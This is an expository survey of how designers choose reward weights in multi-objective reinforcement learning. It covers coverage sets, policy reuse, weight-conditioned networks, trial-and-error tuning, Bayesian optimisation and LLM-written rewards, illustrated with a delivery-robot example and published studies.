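*Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions* shows what accuracy is possible in a small test. An agent crossed a grid to end states worth +1 and −1, and paid a penalty for every step. The researchers solved the problem for six penalties between 0 and 0.5, then fitted a statistical model that predicts returns at other penalties. At four untried values within that range, the typical error was between 0.004 and 0.03. At 0.6, outside the range, it was about 0.22. The predictions are useful where solved cases surround the new one, but they are of the combined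 return, so a designer who wanted the separate objectives would still have to extract them from the slope. (The paper's claim that the return varies smoothly with the weights needs the exception for ties.)

Recorded behaviour also provides partial information. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes tests in a racing game where researchers adjusted the weights of computer-generated rewards until their scores for recorded drives agreed better with those of a successful reward. They then retrained the agent to see what it would do. The new weights improved its performance in one example but were not enough in another. Even if a reward scores recorded drives sensibly, the behaviour that maximises it can be unlike any of them.

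Several algorithms reduce the work by reusing solutions across weights, but they too have to solve some cases first.

### Cheap solutions and good guesses

One objection is that the problem may be easy to solve. Working out the robot's three policies took a few multiplications, and a computer can quickly solve a fully known problem with a few thousand states. In such cases the designer can predict performance by solving the problem for each c she is considering, so the argument is correct but creates no practical difficulty.

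Theory supports this objection. A finite, discounted problem with known transition probabilities can be written as a linear programme, which optimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. The programme has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each action in each state. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians have long had methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the programme, but the number of arithmetic operations could also grow with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026, OpenAI removed that dependence with a "strongly polynomial" algorithm. Kalai (2026) lists another result from the same release in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. It is a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games of chance in which both players see everything, and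 Markov decision processes are the one-player case of these games.

So there is no general barrier to computing the optimum for problems that can be written out in full. Writing them out is the hard part, and a faster linear-programming algorithm does not make it easier. There may be far too many states to list, as in backgammon, and the designer seldom knows the transition probabilities.

Language models have also made solving easier in practice. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models a plain description of problems in inventory control, queueing networks and product selection, and a tool for running code. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the test cases, even when it had to write one general algorithm before seeing any of them. For well-specified problems of this kind, a designer could probably get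 a table of weights and outcomes without hiring a specialist. The predictions would still come from solving the problem, and someone would first have to specify it well.

Experienced designers might also guess well without solving the problem. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) partly supports this. In its simulations of people's arm movements, performance was quite robust to changes in the weights. When the reward had no effort term, varying the weight on distance over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. But the agent failed at the task when the weight on effort was too large, and the threshold depended on the effort model.

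Weight regions are wide, so most small changes don't cross a border. Someone who has watched many agents in similar settings can therefore often predict correctly that performance will be about the same as last time. These predictions rely on problems that she or others have already solved. They are least reliable when the setting is new or a border is near, and she may have no way of noticing either. At c = 26, for example, a prediction based on years of experience with the original warehouse would be wrong on the day the gate opened.

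There is also evidence that people guess badly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier research in which tuning as few as four weights proved surprisingly difficult, even in problems small enough to list every state. Shi and Knox observe that expert practitioners commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error, which they would have little reason to do if they could foresee the results. Even a guess that works may not be the best one. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a device that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single hand-designed reward and got acceptable results, but the second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

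Software can reject some candidate reward functions before training agents on them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write several reward functions for each task, then filters out redundant or doubtful ones based on the agreement between them, which reduces the number of simulations. The method still tunes the weights of the remaining functions by training agents and measuring their performance.

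### When the learner misses the optimum

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent always finds the optimal policy. Real learning algorithms often don't, so *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) includes the algorithm, its training time and its starting conditions in the definition of the problem. The best reward is then the one whose trained agent performs best, regardless of how well the theoretically optimal policy would perform.

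For the robot at c = 28, the fast way has an average return only 0.6 higher per shift than the slow way, and luck with collisions causes far larger differences between shifts. A learner that simply compared average returns would need about 11,500 shifts on each way before that gap was twice its standard error. With less experience, one training run may settle on the fast way and the next on the slow way. The designer would then see 60 parcels from one robot and 30 from the other, with the same weights, warehouse and algorithm. Singh and colleagues dealt with chance in their experiment by averaging fitness over many simulated lifetimes, each with slightly different random starting values, but an average is less help to someone installing a single robot.

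Some limitations make an agent miss the optimum every time. Suppose the robot plans only 10 steps ahead, and the collision penalty again arrives 30 steps late. The robot's plans never include the penalty, so it takes the fast way at both c = 25 and c = 2,500. A designer who had solved the problem perfectly would wrongly predict the detour at the higher value. To find out what this robot does, she has to run its own planning procedure.

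## Learning policies for many weights and choosing afterwards

If the designer of the delivery robot can only learn what a value of c does by solving the problem, she could solve it for every c before picking one. She could then compare the outcomes of the fast way, the slow way and the detour, and choose the one she prefers without deciding how many parcels a collision is worth.

These three policies form a convex coverage set, a set that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Several methods compute such a set or approximate it with fewer policies or a single neural network.

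### When to postpone the choice

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations, which differ in when the weights become known. They illustrate two with a public transport system that should have short journeys and little pollution.

In the "unknown weights" situation, the weights become known too late to use in planning. For example, economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, but the market price of the pollution credits the operator buys changes constantly. If the operator can't compute a new plan every day, it can compute a convex coverage set once and then look up the best policy for each day's price.

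In the "decision support" situation, nobody can specify the weights, even when it is time to choose a policy. For example, a new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Roijers and colleagues object to estimating the view's value from the fall in nearby house prices, because this forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way. They would rather have software keep only the policies that are optimal for some weights and let people choose among them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that a system's stakeholders could make this choice themselves.

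In the "known weights" situation, no choice has to be postponed until after learning. An ordinary learning algorithm is enough if the utility function is a weighted sum, and special methods are useful only if it is non-linear.

The robot's designer, who has no market rate for collisions, needs decision support.

### Keeping a set of return vectors

Value iteration, a standard method for solving a fully known problem, estimates the best return after taking each action in each state. It repeatedly recalculates each estimate as the immediate reward plus the discounted maximum of the estimates for the actions in the next state. The maximum depends on the weights, so the calculation has to start again when the weights change.

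Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration replaces each number with a set of return vectors and keeps every vector needed for some choice of weights. For the robot, the method can work backwards from the end of the shift.

With one step left, the robot can make a fast trip, which gives (1, 0.02), or stand still, which gives (0, 0). With two steps left, it can choose either of these at each step, or use both steps for one slow trip. The possible results are (2, 0.04), (1, 0.02), (1, 0.005) and (0, 0). The method discards (1, 0.02) because a slow trip delivers the same number of parcels more safely, and keeps the other three because each is best for some c.

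| Steps left | Vectors kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.02), (0, 0) | One fast trip, or stands still |
| 2 | (2, 0.04), (1, 0.005), (0, 0) | Two fast trips, one slow trip, or stands still |
| 3 | (3, 0.06), (2, 0.025), (1, 0) | Three fast trips, one fast and one slow trip, or one detour |

After 60 steps, the vectors left are (60, 1.2), (30, 0.15) and (20, 0). For any fixed value of c, the highest score among the vectors in each set changes from step to step exactly as in ordinary value iteration, so the method solves the problem for every c at once.

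The amount of computation rises quickly when an action can lead to several next states, because the method must combine each vector from one next state with each vector from the others before discarding any. If each set contains n vectors and there are d reward basis functions, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that this multiplies the work of ordinary value iteration by up to about n^d when d is even. With 100 vectors and four basis functions, the factor is 100 million. They expected the extra work to be manageable with five or fewer basis functions, which seems optimistic unless the sets stay small. In the worst case, every policy is optimal for some weights and the method can discard none.

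Another difficulty is that when a person picks a return vector instead of weights, the agent may not be able to tell from its state alone what to do next. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) gives an example of two policies, with return vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4), that reach the same state after the same first move. The paper's algorithm gives each path a label, called a colour, and looks up the next action from the state and the colour. It also shows the user undiscounted totals, because discounting can change which trade-offs are on offer. The robot's designer would therefore see collisions per shift instead of a discounted figure that she would have to interpret.

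### Combining a few solved policies

Suppose the designer again has only the optimal policies for c = 20 (the fast way) and c = 80 (the detour). She can still use them at other values of c. Barreto and colleagues store each policy's successor features separately for every first action, so the agent can calculate the score it would get by taking any action and then following one of the stored policies. In generalised policy improvement, the agent calculates this score for every action and every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest score. It repeats this in each state, so its overall behaviour can differ from all the stored policies.

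At c = 30, a whole shift scores 24 on the fast way and 20 on detours. One slow trip followed by 58 fast ones scores 0.85 + 58 × 0.4 = 24.05, so the robot starts with a slow trip. A slow trip scores higher in the same comparison each time, so the robot works the slow way all shift. It gets the optimal return of 25.5, although neither of its stored policies is the slow way.

At c = 50, the method chooses the worse route. If the robot makes one slow trip, it has time for 19 detours afterwards, for a total score of 19.75. Twenty detours score 20, so the robot takes the detour every time, although taking the slow way every time would score 22.5.

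Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones, provided the successor features are exact. They also proved that its return falls short of the optimum by at most

2(φ_max × D + ε) / (1 − γ),

where φ_max is the greatest length of the vector of basis functions at any step, D is the distance from the new weights to the nearest solved weights, and ε is the largest error in the predicted returns. With φ_max = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 0.1 and no errors, the bound is 20. If the weight vector has length 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so a guaranteed loss of no more than 20 is useful but not very reassuring. The bound also covers only the weighted return, not parcels and collisions separately.

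Barreto and colleagues tested the method with an agent that had to collect or avoid three kinds of object on the way to a goal, and they changed the weights 250 times. The method's average return was more than double that of a competing method that also reused old policies.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) addresses the failure at c = 50. The "option keyboard" has a second learner that chooses the weights for generalised policy improvement in each state, and these can differ from the designer's weights. At c = 50, the second learner can make the robot take the slow way by using c = 30 instead. The robot can then reproduce all three policies in the convex coverage set from the two it has stored.

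Their algorithm also chooses which policies to store. It starts with one policy, trains the second learner, and looks for weights at which the keyboard cannot produce some better action. It then trains a policy for one of those weights, adds it to the store, and repeats the process until it finds no more such weights. The researchers proved that the final store is no larger than the convex coverage set and that the keyboard can use it to act optimally for any weights.

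Storing fewer policies is valuable because convex coverage sets often grow exponentially with the number of basis functions. In a mining-cart problem with three basis functions, the keyboard came close to the best possible results with only two or three stored policies. In tests with a simulated robot arm, its lead over a method that builds a convex coverage set grew as the number of basis functions rose from two to eight. Alegre and colleagues counted the second learner's training as part of the keyboard's total training, which made the comparison fair. However, the second learner still has to find the right behaviour for every choice of weights, so the keyboard shifts some of the work to that learner without eliminating it. The proof also assumes that this learner finishes its training, which is hard to confirm in a large problem.

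### One network for all weights

A single neural network that takes the reward weights as input can replace the stored policies. The difficulty is training it to perform well for all the weights the designer might enter.

Abels and colleagues showed in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* how easily such a network forgets. They changed the weights of the mining-cart problem every 50,000 steps and measured how far the agent fell short of the optimum late in training. A network that trained only on the current weights fell short by 0.316 per episode on average. When each update also included some weights from earlier in training, the shortfall was 0.184. It dropped to 0.068 when the researchers also kept a memory of runs with very different return vectors, so that recent experience did not displace everything else.

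Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, made better use of what the agent had already learned. When their algorithm updates the network for one choice of weights, it also considers behaviour learned for other weights, and uses it if it scores higher for the current weights. One of their tests was a branching tree in which each end point offered different amounts of six nutrients and was optimal for some weights. The network found nearly all the end points when there were 32, but a smaller share when there were 128. The researchers note that when there are many separate solutions, the network's training error changes unevenly, which makes it hard to minimise.

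In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a physical robot. They trained a network to copy recorded human movements, using seven reward terms, including ones for matching the upper body's position, matching speed and moving smoothly. They drew new random weights for each training episode. Training took about five days for each character, after which an operator could change the weights while the robot was moving.

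The real robot's joints shook more than the simulated ones, and the operators reduced the shaking by raising the weight on smoothness. For a double pirouette, they needed a high weight on speed at the start, so that the robot could build up enough rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about a day. With an ordinary policy, every new set of weights would have required another training run.

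A network trained only for equal weights, however, learned faster and reached a higher total reward than AMOR did at the same weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. They also had to choose a scale for each reward term before training, and they based these scales on earlier work. As with the submarine and its treasures, the scales affect how much of the weight range each behaviour occupies, so the designer still makes some decisions about the trade-off before training.

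*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the weakness of such networks mainly to adding up the objectives too early in each update. If one objective favours an action and another disfavours it, the two signals partly cancel before the network can learn from either. In the paper's tests, this cancellation removed 50–65% of the signal's size at every update.

Some networks are trained very little on the weights a user might request. This can happen with a common shortcut, which relabels a finished run as if the user had requested the trade-off the agent happened to achieve. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem using the example of a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling replaces all the weights requested during the run with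 the one narrow trade-off the robot achieved before it fell.

Average scores can hide such gaps. In the version of the submarine problem where one policy is optimal for 95% of the weight space, a network that had learned only that policy would be optimal for 95% of evenly sampled weights. Its average score would look excellent even though it offered no choice of policy. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which deals with a steerable humanoid, reports both average utility over sampled weights and a measure of the quality of the Pareto front.

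The number of possible weight combinations also rises steeply with the number of objectives. If the weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 8,008 for seven. Faster computing offsets some of this growth. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) approximated sets of Pareto-optimal policies within minutes by running many simulations in parallel on graphics processors, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods on ordinary processors. Their examples include a simulated humanoid with six objectives. When a designer can simulate a problem this quickly, computing time is no longer a strong reason to commit to weights in advance.

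### Interpolating between solved weights

In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How estimate returns at untried weights with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve through the solved cases and gives a margin of error between them. They hope a self-driving car could use such estimates to adapt to a passenger's preferences without retraining.

They argue that the best return changes smoothly with the weights, so one can also interpolate smoothly between policies. Their proof limits how steeply the best return can change with the weights, but it does not rule out corners like the robot's at c ≈ 28.6, where the optimal policy jumps and the claim about policies fails.

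Suppose the designer has solved the problem at c = 20 and c = 40, where the best returns are 36 and 24. A straight line between them predicts 30 at c = 30, but the true value is 25.5. The line's slope of −0.6 would mean 0.6 collisions and 48 parcels a shift. The robot can't achieve this, since even the best mixture of the fast and slow ways has 0.78 collisions for 48 parcels. A Gaussian process with more solved points would do better, but she would need some of them close to the corner, and she doesn't know where it is.

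The experiments are a weak test of this difficulty. In one grid test, Kusari and How varied the penalty for reaching a bad end state. Most predictions were almost perfect, but largely because the penalty had little effect on the value of the other states. On a grid with coloured objects and a more complicated reward, the typical error was between 0.16 and 0.28 as they varied the main reward between 0.5 and 1. In a pendulum test, they list the test weight among the weights they had already solved, so it is unclear how much interpolation was involved.

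Trade-offs can change smoothly if the designer replaces the weighted sum with a different rule. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* studies a smoothed version of a rule for reducing the largest weighted shortfall from a target on any objective. For problems small enough to store in a table, and under mild conditions on the preferences, the paper proves that each set of preferences has exactly one best return vector, which changes gradually as the preferences change. Such a rule could favour a mixture of the fast and slow ways, which a weighted sum never ranks above the better of the two.

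### Somebody still has to choose

With two objectives and three policies, the designer can read the outcomes in a few seconds. She sees the fast way's 1.2 collisions before she installs the robot, so they won't surprise her as they did at c = 25. She can pick the slow way without knowing that her choice fits any c from 28.6 to 66.7.

Choosing is harder when there are thousands of policies. Alegre and colleagues tried 8,192 random sets of weights on AMOR and found that none of the resulting return vectors dominated another, so discarding dominated policies would not have narrowed the choice. Nobody can compare 8,192 lists of seven numbers. The robot's operators instead changed the weights and watched what happened. This was still trial and error, but each result took seconds instead of days.

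Return vectors can also leave out what matters to the person choosing. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that policies with indistinguishable expected returns may behave quite differently. The slow way, for example, would appear as (30, 0.15) whether or not it blocks the fire door. They propose charts and measurements that highlight such differences, so she knows which policies to inspect more closely.

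A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights, but only in the environment for which it was computed. When somebody opens the gate behind the warehouse, the slow way no longer belongs in the set, and a designer who had chosen it should choose again. She can do so only if somebody notices the change and recomputes the set.

Even an accurate and complete set of policies doesn't settle disagreements about values. Suppose the warehouse manager prefers 60 parcels and 1.2 collisions, while the safety officer prefers 20 parcels and no collisions. Both have read the table correctly and picked a Pareto-optimal policy. They now know exactly what they disagree about, but further training can't determine which policy they should install.

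## Finding weights by trial and error

Most designers pick some weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the weights and train again until they are satisfied, rather than computing a whole set of policies and choosing one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had done the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions a joking name for the practice, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

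The designer of the delivery robot could get through this loop quickly. At c = 10 she sees 1.2 collisions a shift, which is more than she will accept. At c = 100 the robot takes the detour and delivers only 20 parcels, which is too few. At c = 50 it takes the slow way, and she accepts that policy. In three training runs, she happened to see every policy worth considering. If she had tried 10 and then 40, she would have stopped at the slow way without seeing the detour's results.

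Other designers need far more time and hardware for each run. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, training one racing agent to production standard takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so three tries would take about a month. The researchers trained their trial agents for only a fifth of the usual length, and say that these agents had probably not converged. A designer who shortens training this way judges her weights by a policy that a full run might not produce.

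### Five objections to the loop

Hayes and colleagues describe how trial and error would work in their reservoir example. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for generating power and a penalty for each step on which the farms are short of water. The engineer then trains a policy, adjusting the numbers and retraining until it behaves acceptably. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this process.

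Searching for weights by trial and error is "semi-blind" because the engineer sees only the policies for the weights she tries. The policy she accepts can therefore be arbitrarily far from the best available. In the two wet-clutch studies cited as evidence, a wider search improved on an acceptable hand-designed reward.

They also object that the wrong people end up deciding. An engineer who sets the reservoir's weights has to guess both what the government wants and how the weights will change the policy. The operator who doubles the weight on power to get twice the output is making the second guess. Wind farms have the same problem, because turbines that produce more power also wear out faster. Engineers often set the weights on power and wear from operators' experience, although nobody yet knows exactly how control decisions affect future maintenance costs. Hayes and colleagues would rather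 show the operators a range of policies and let them choose.

The third objection is that a single number does little to explain the agent's behavior. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent trained on one combined reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with a separate value for each objective could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object that the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, or that such a small risk is worth taking to save a vase.

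Finally, a weighted sum cannot express every preference, and people change their minds, after which somebody has to retrain the agent.

Some of these objections, such as the limits of a weighted sum, apply however the designer finds her weights. The lack of explanation is easy to fix, because she can train on the sum and still log parcels and collisions separately. If she also keeps every policy she trains, she can try c = 10, 50 and 100, then give the warehouse manager a table of all three outcomes and let him choose. Engineers take the decision away from others mainly when they discard the policies they didn't like. It is harder to learn what she missed, because she has no record of a policy she never trained.

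### Weights that suit one learner

Weights tuned with one learning algorithm may work badly with another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of the grid world where Singh and colleagues had looked for the best penalty on thirst. The agent now has 200 steps to eat as often as it can, and its reward again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers allowed nine values for each number and removed the combinations that obviously reward endless drinking, which left 5,196 reward functions.

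They trained ten agents on each of these with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents were not hungry, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They also compared four different algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

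| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that when one reward function beats another under one setting, it also wins under the other setting only 56% of the time. One of the most extreme cases was a reward function that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry on about 24% of training steps, compared with about 3% with a discount factor of 0.99.

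These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy as well as the learning. The learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, is a cleaner test because it doesn't affect the optimal policy, and the correlation was still only 0.11. But the scores counted every step of training, so fast learning raised them as much as good final behaviour did. Each score was also an average over only ten agents, and chance variation in such small samples pushes rank correlations towards zero. For example, one reward function scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. When the researchers repeated that comparison with thirty runs each, the scores were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. Some shrinkage is normal when an extreme case is retested, and the remaining gap is still large.

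Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do the tuning. All had experience of reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, with a $10 bonus for those who produced the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

Food and water could be in any two corners of the grid, and the reward was supposed to work for every arrangement. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. If the food is far enough away, the optimal policy is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 on most steps. Whether these values worked depended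 on the arrangement, much as the delivery robot with c = 26 took different routes depending on the gate.

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. Judging states without considering how rewards accumulate is the same mistake the designer made in comparing one collision with one pile of parcels, and experience in the field did not prevent it.

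The researchers also checked whether participants had overfitted by choosing a reward function that suited one particular learner. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. It was easy to be counted as overfitting, because "clearly better" meant four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode, and someone who had tried four reward functions had nine chances to meet that standard.

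Some gaps were far larger. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The numbers in the submitted function were mostly 50 to 150 times larger than those in the dropped one. Multiplying a whole reward function by 100 doesn't change which policy is optimal, but Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards can stop some learning algorithms from converging. In practice, then, the overall size of the weights can matter as well as their ratio.

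A small adjustment to an algorithm can change which weight works best, even without retraining. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tests ways of steering an already trained robot towards a user's preference. A weight of 1 on the preference worked best when the steering algorithm's step size was 8, but its score fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked well at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest.

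### Letting software choose the next weights

Tuning weights by hand is laborious even without waiting for an agent to train. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated moon lander using only recorded landings. They saw 15 pairs of clips, with an expert's preference for each pair, and checked whether their weights gave the preferred landing a higher return. Six also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences overall. These six adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times for the other five.

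The researchers then trained agents on the final weights. Agents from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. Even the better group's agents missed the pad more than a third of the time, and the size of the difference between groups is very uncertain because so few people took part.

Each trial of new weights takes a complete training run, so it is worth choosing them carefully. In Bayesian optimisation, software makes that choice. After each run, it fits a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Kusari and How used, to the results so far, and then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score. Suppose the best score so far is 31. The model predicts 30, give or take 1, at one untried setting and 29, give or take 6, at another. The expected improvement is about 0.08 at the first setting and 1.5 at the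 second, more uncertain one, so the software tries the second despite its lower predicted score.

In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) used this method for Facebook's video player. Every few seconds, the player picks a bitrate for the next piece of video. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture, but the video stalls if the network can't keep up. The reward had terms for the bitrate, the length of a stall and whether a stall occurred. The search set three weights and two exponents, so it also adjusted the shape of two basis functions.

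The team wanted to beat the existing player on both picture quality and stalls, but Mao and colleagues point out that this goal does not fix the weights. The team had the software search for the best picture quality that did not make stalls more than 5% worse. They stated their preference in terms of measured outcomes and treated the weights only as settings, so nobody had to decide how many stalls a sharper picture was worth.

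The search began with 64 random settings. Within three more rounds, it found the best trade-offs seen in the simulator, including a few that beat the existing player on both measures. The engineers picked a policy from these and replaced its trained network with a simple, checkable linear rule that imitated it. Over a week and more than 30 million viewing sessions, the new player raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On slow connections, the improvements were 5.9% and 2.4%.

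Mao and colleagues found that Gaussian processes modelled the training results very well because small changes to the reward led to small changes in the outcome. The robot's deliveries, by contrast, halve between c = 28 and c = 29. The robot has only three ways of working, while the video player makes a fresh choice every few seconds in conditions that vary continuously. A small change in the weights moves the point at which the player switches to a lower bitrate, so only decisions near that point change. Each of those decisions still jumps from one bitrate to another, but the average over thousands of sessions hardly moves. The player's policy also chose bitrates with some randomness during training, which smooths the response to the weights in the same way as a bonus for unpredictability. Any small jumps that remain could be hidden by the variation between training runs.

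So the finding is plausible for video, but it is an observation about one problem, and Mao and colleagues report no separate test of it. In other tasks, changing a weight can make little difference over some ranges and a sharp difference at certain points. In the arm simulations of *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, too large a weight on effort made the agent fail, but any weight from 0.125 to 1 on the bonus for success gave good results in a tracking task.

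If the software assumed a smooth curve for the delivery robot, it would make the same mistake as the designer who interpolated between c = 20 and c = 40. Trying c = 30 would immediately reveal the error, so the wrong assumption would waste training runs but not corrupt the results. The risk is greater for methods that predict behaviour without those runs, because no trial corrects the prediction. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) trains a simulated two-joint arm at two settings of a reward weight, 1 and 5, and infers how it would behave at 2, 3 and 4. The best of its methods earned an average reward of −6.09 at those settings, and the worst earned −6.71.

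### Rewards written by language models

Bayesian optimisation can adjust the numbers in a reward function but cannot add a missing term. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write the whole reward function as code, including both terms and weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which puts 14 of these methods into one framework. Nearly all of them follow the same loop as the human designer. The language model writes several candidate rewards, software checks that the code runs, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the most successful reward using feedback on the results.

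In one round of Eureka, an influential early method, the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Each was a serious attempt by a model that had the environment's source code, and still only training separated the good from the useless. (Since the method trained only one policy on each reward, luck may explain part of the spread.)

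The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, and most performed about equally well. They also tested 30 individual design choices, such as how much of the conversation the model can see. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that did best on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the model
- ranking candidates by success at the task
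- showing the model its last four turns

Many of the researchers' ideas made no clear difference, so intuition seems nearly as unreliable for designing the search as for choosing weights.

Improvements shrank in later rounds. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the models mainly tune the coefficients. When the researchers divided 16 candidates among anywhere from one to 16 rounds, the number of rounds made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, a single round of 16 tended to do worst, so feedback helps when the first attempts fail.

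They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, which the models never saw. On the ten arm-manipulation tasks, this distance did not shrink over five rounds, and on average it grew slightly. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies either. Many different rewards can therefore lead to good behaviour, and a successful search doesn't have to converge on one correct set of weights.

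Language models may also be poor at tuning numbers. Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's results sometimes got worse from one round to the next, and that in 75% of those cases the language model had changed only the weights. On one task, the model kept alternating between the same few settings. In their own method, the language model writes the reward terms and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights. With the same number of simulations, this method succeeded 67.5% of the time on 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. Performance dropped when they had the language model set the weights instead and kept the rest of the method the same.

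Trial and error is also wasteful. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) note that one trial can take hours and a full search hundreds of hours. In the searches they examined, 77% of the 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt. When they let a language-model agent choose what to read from the full record of past trials, including error messages, success on ten manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the other methods.

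A more efficient search helps only if the score measures what people want. Two of BIRD's creators watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done it naturally. On the two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward. The researchers also wrote two simple routines by hand, one that hopped along backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

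A human designer who watches the behaviour has an advantage here, because she can notice things that no term in the reward measures, but she can't see force on a video. The raters' judgements of success agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores on simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36). A language model that judged the same clips was least accurate on the best policies, which is a serious weakness in a search that has to choose between good candidates. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, though few people would disagree about an obvious failure such as hopping backwards instead of walking.

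### What a successful trial establishes

A successful trial shows that a set of weights produced a policy with certain results in one environment, using one algorithm and length of training. A designer who plans to deploy that policy in the same environment may not need to know anything else. Facebook's engineers, for example, deployed a policy, and the reward weights used to train it had no further effect on users' video. The weights matter again when somebody uses them to train another agent.

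A failed trial is harder to interpret. If the robot still takes the fast way at c = 40, the designer may conclude that the penalty is too small when the learner has actually missed the optimum. Raising c might then appear to fix the problem, and she would keep a weight that compensates for a fault in one algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Whoever replaces the algorithm can then change the second definition and judge the result by the first.

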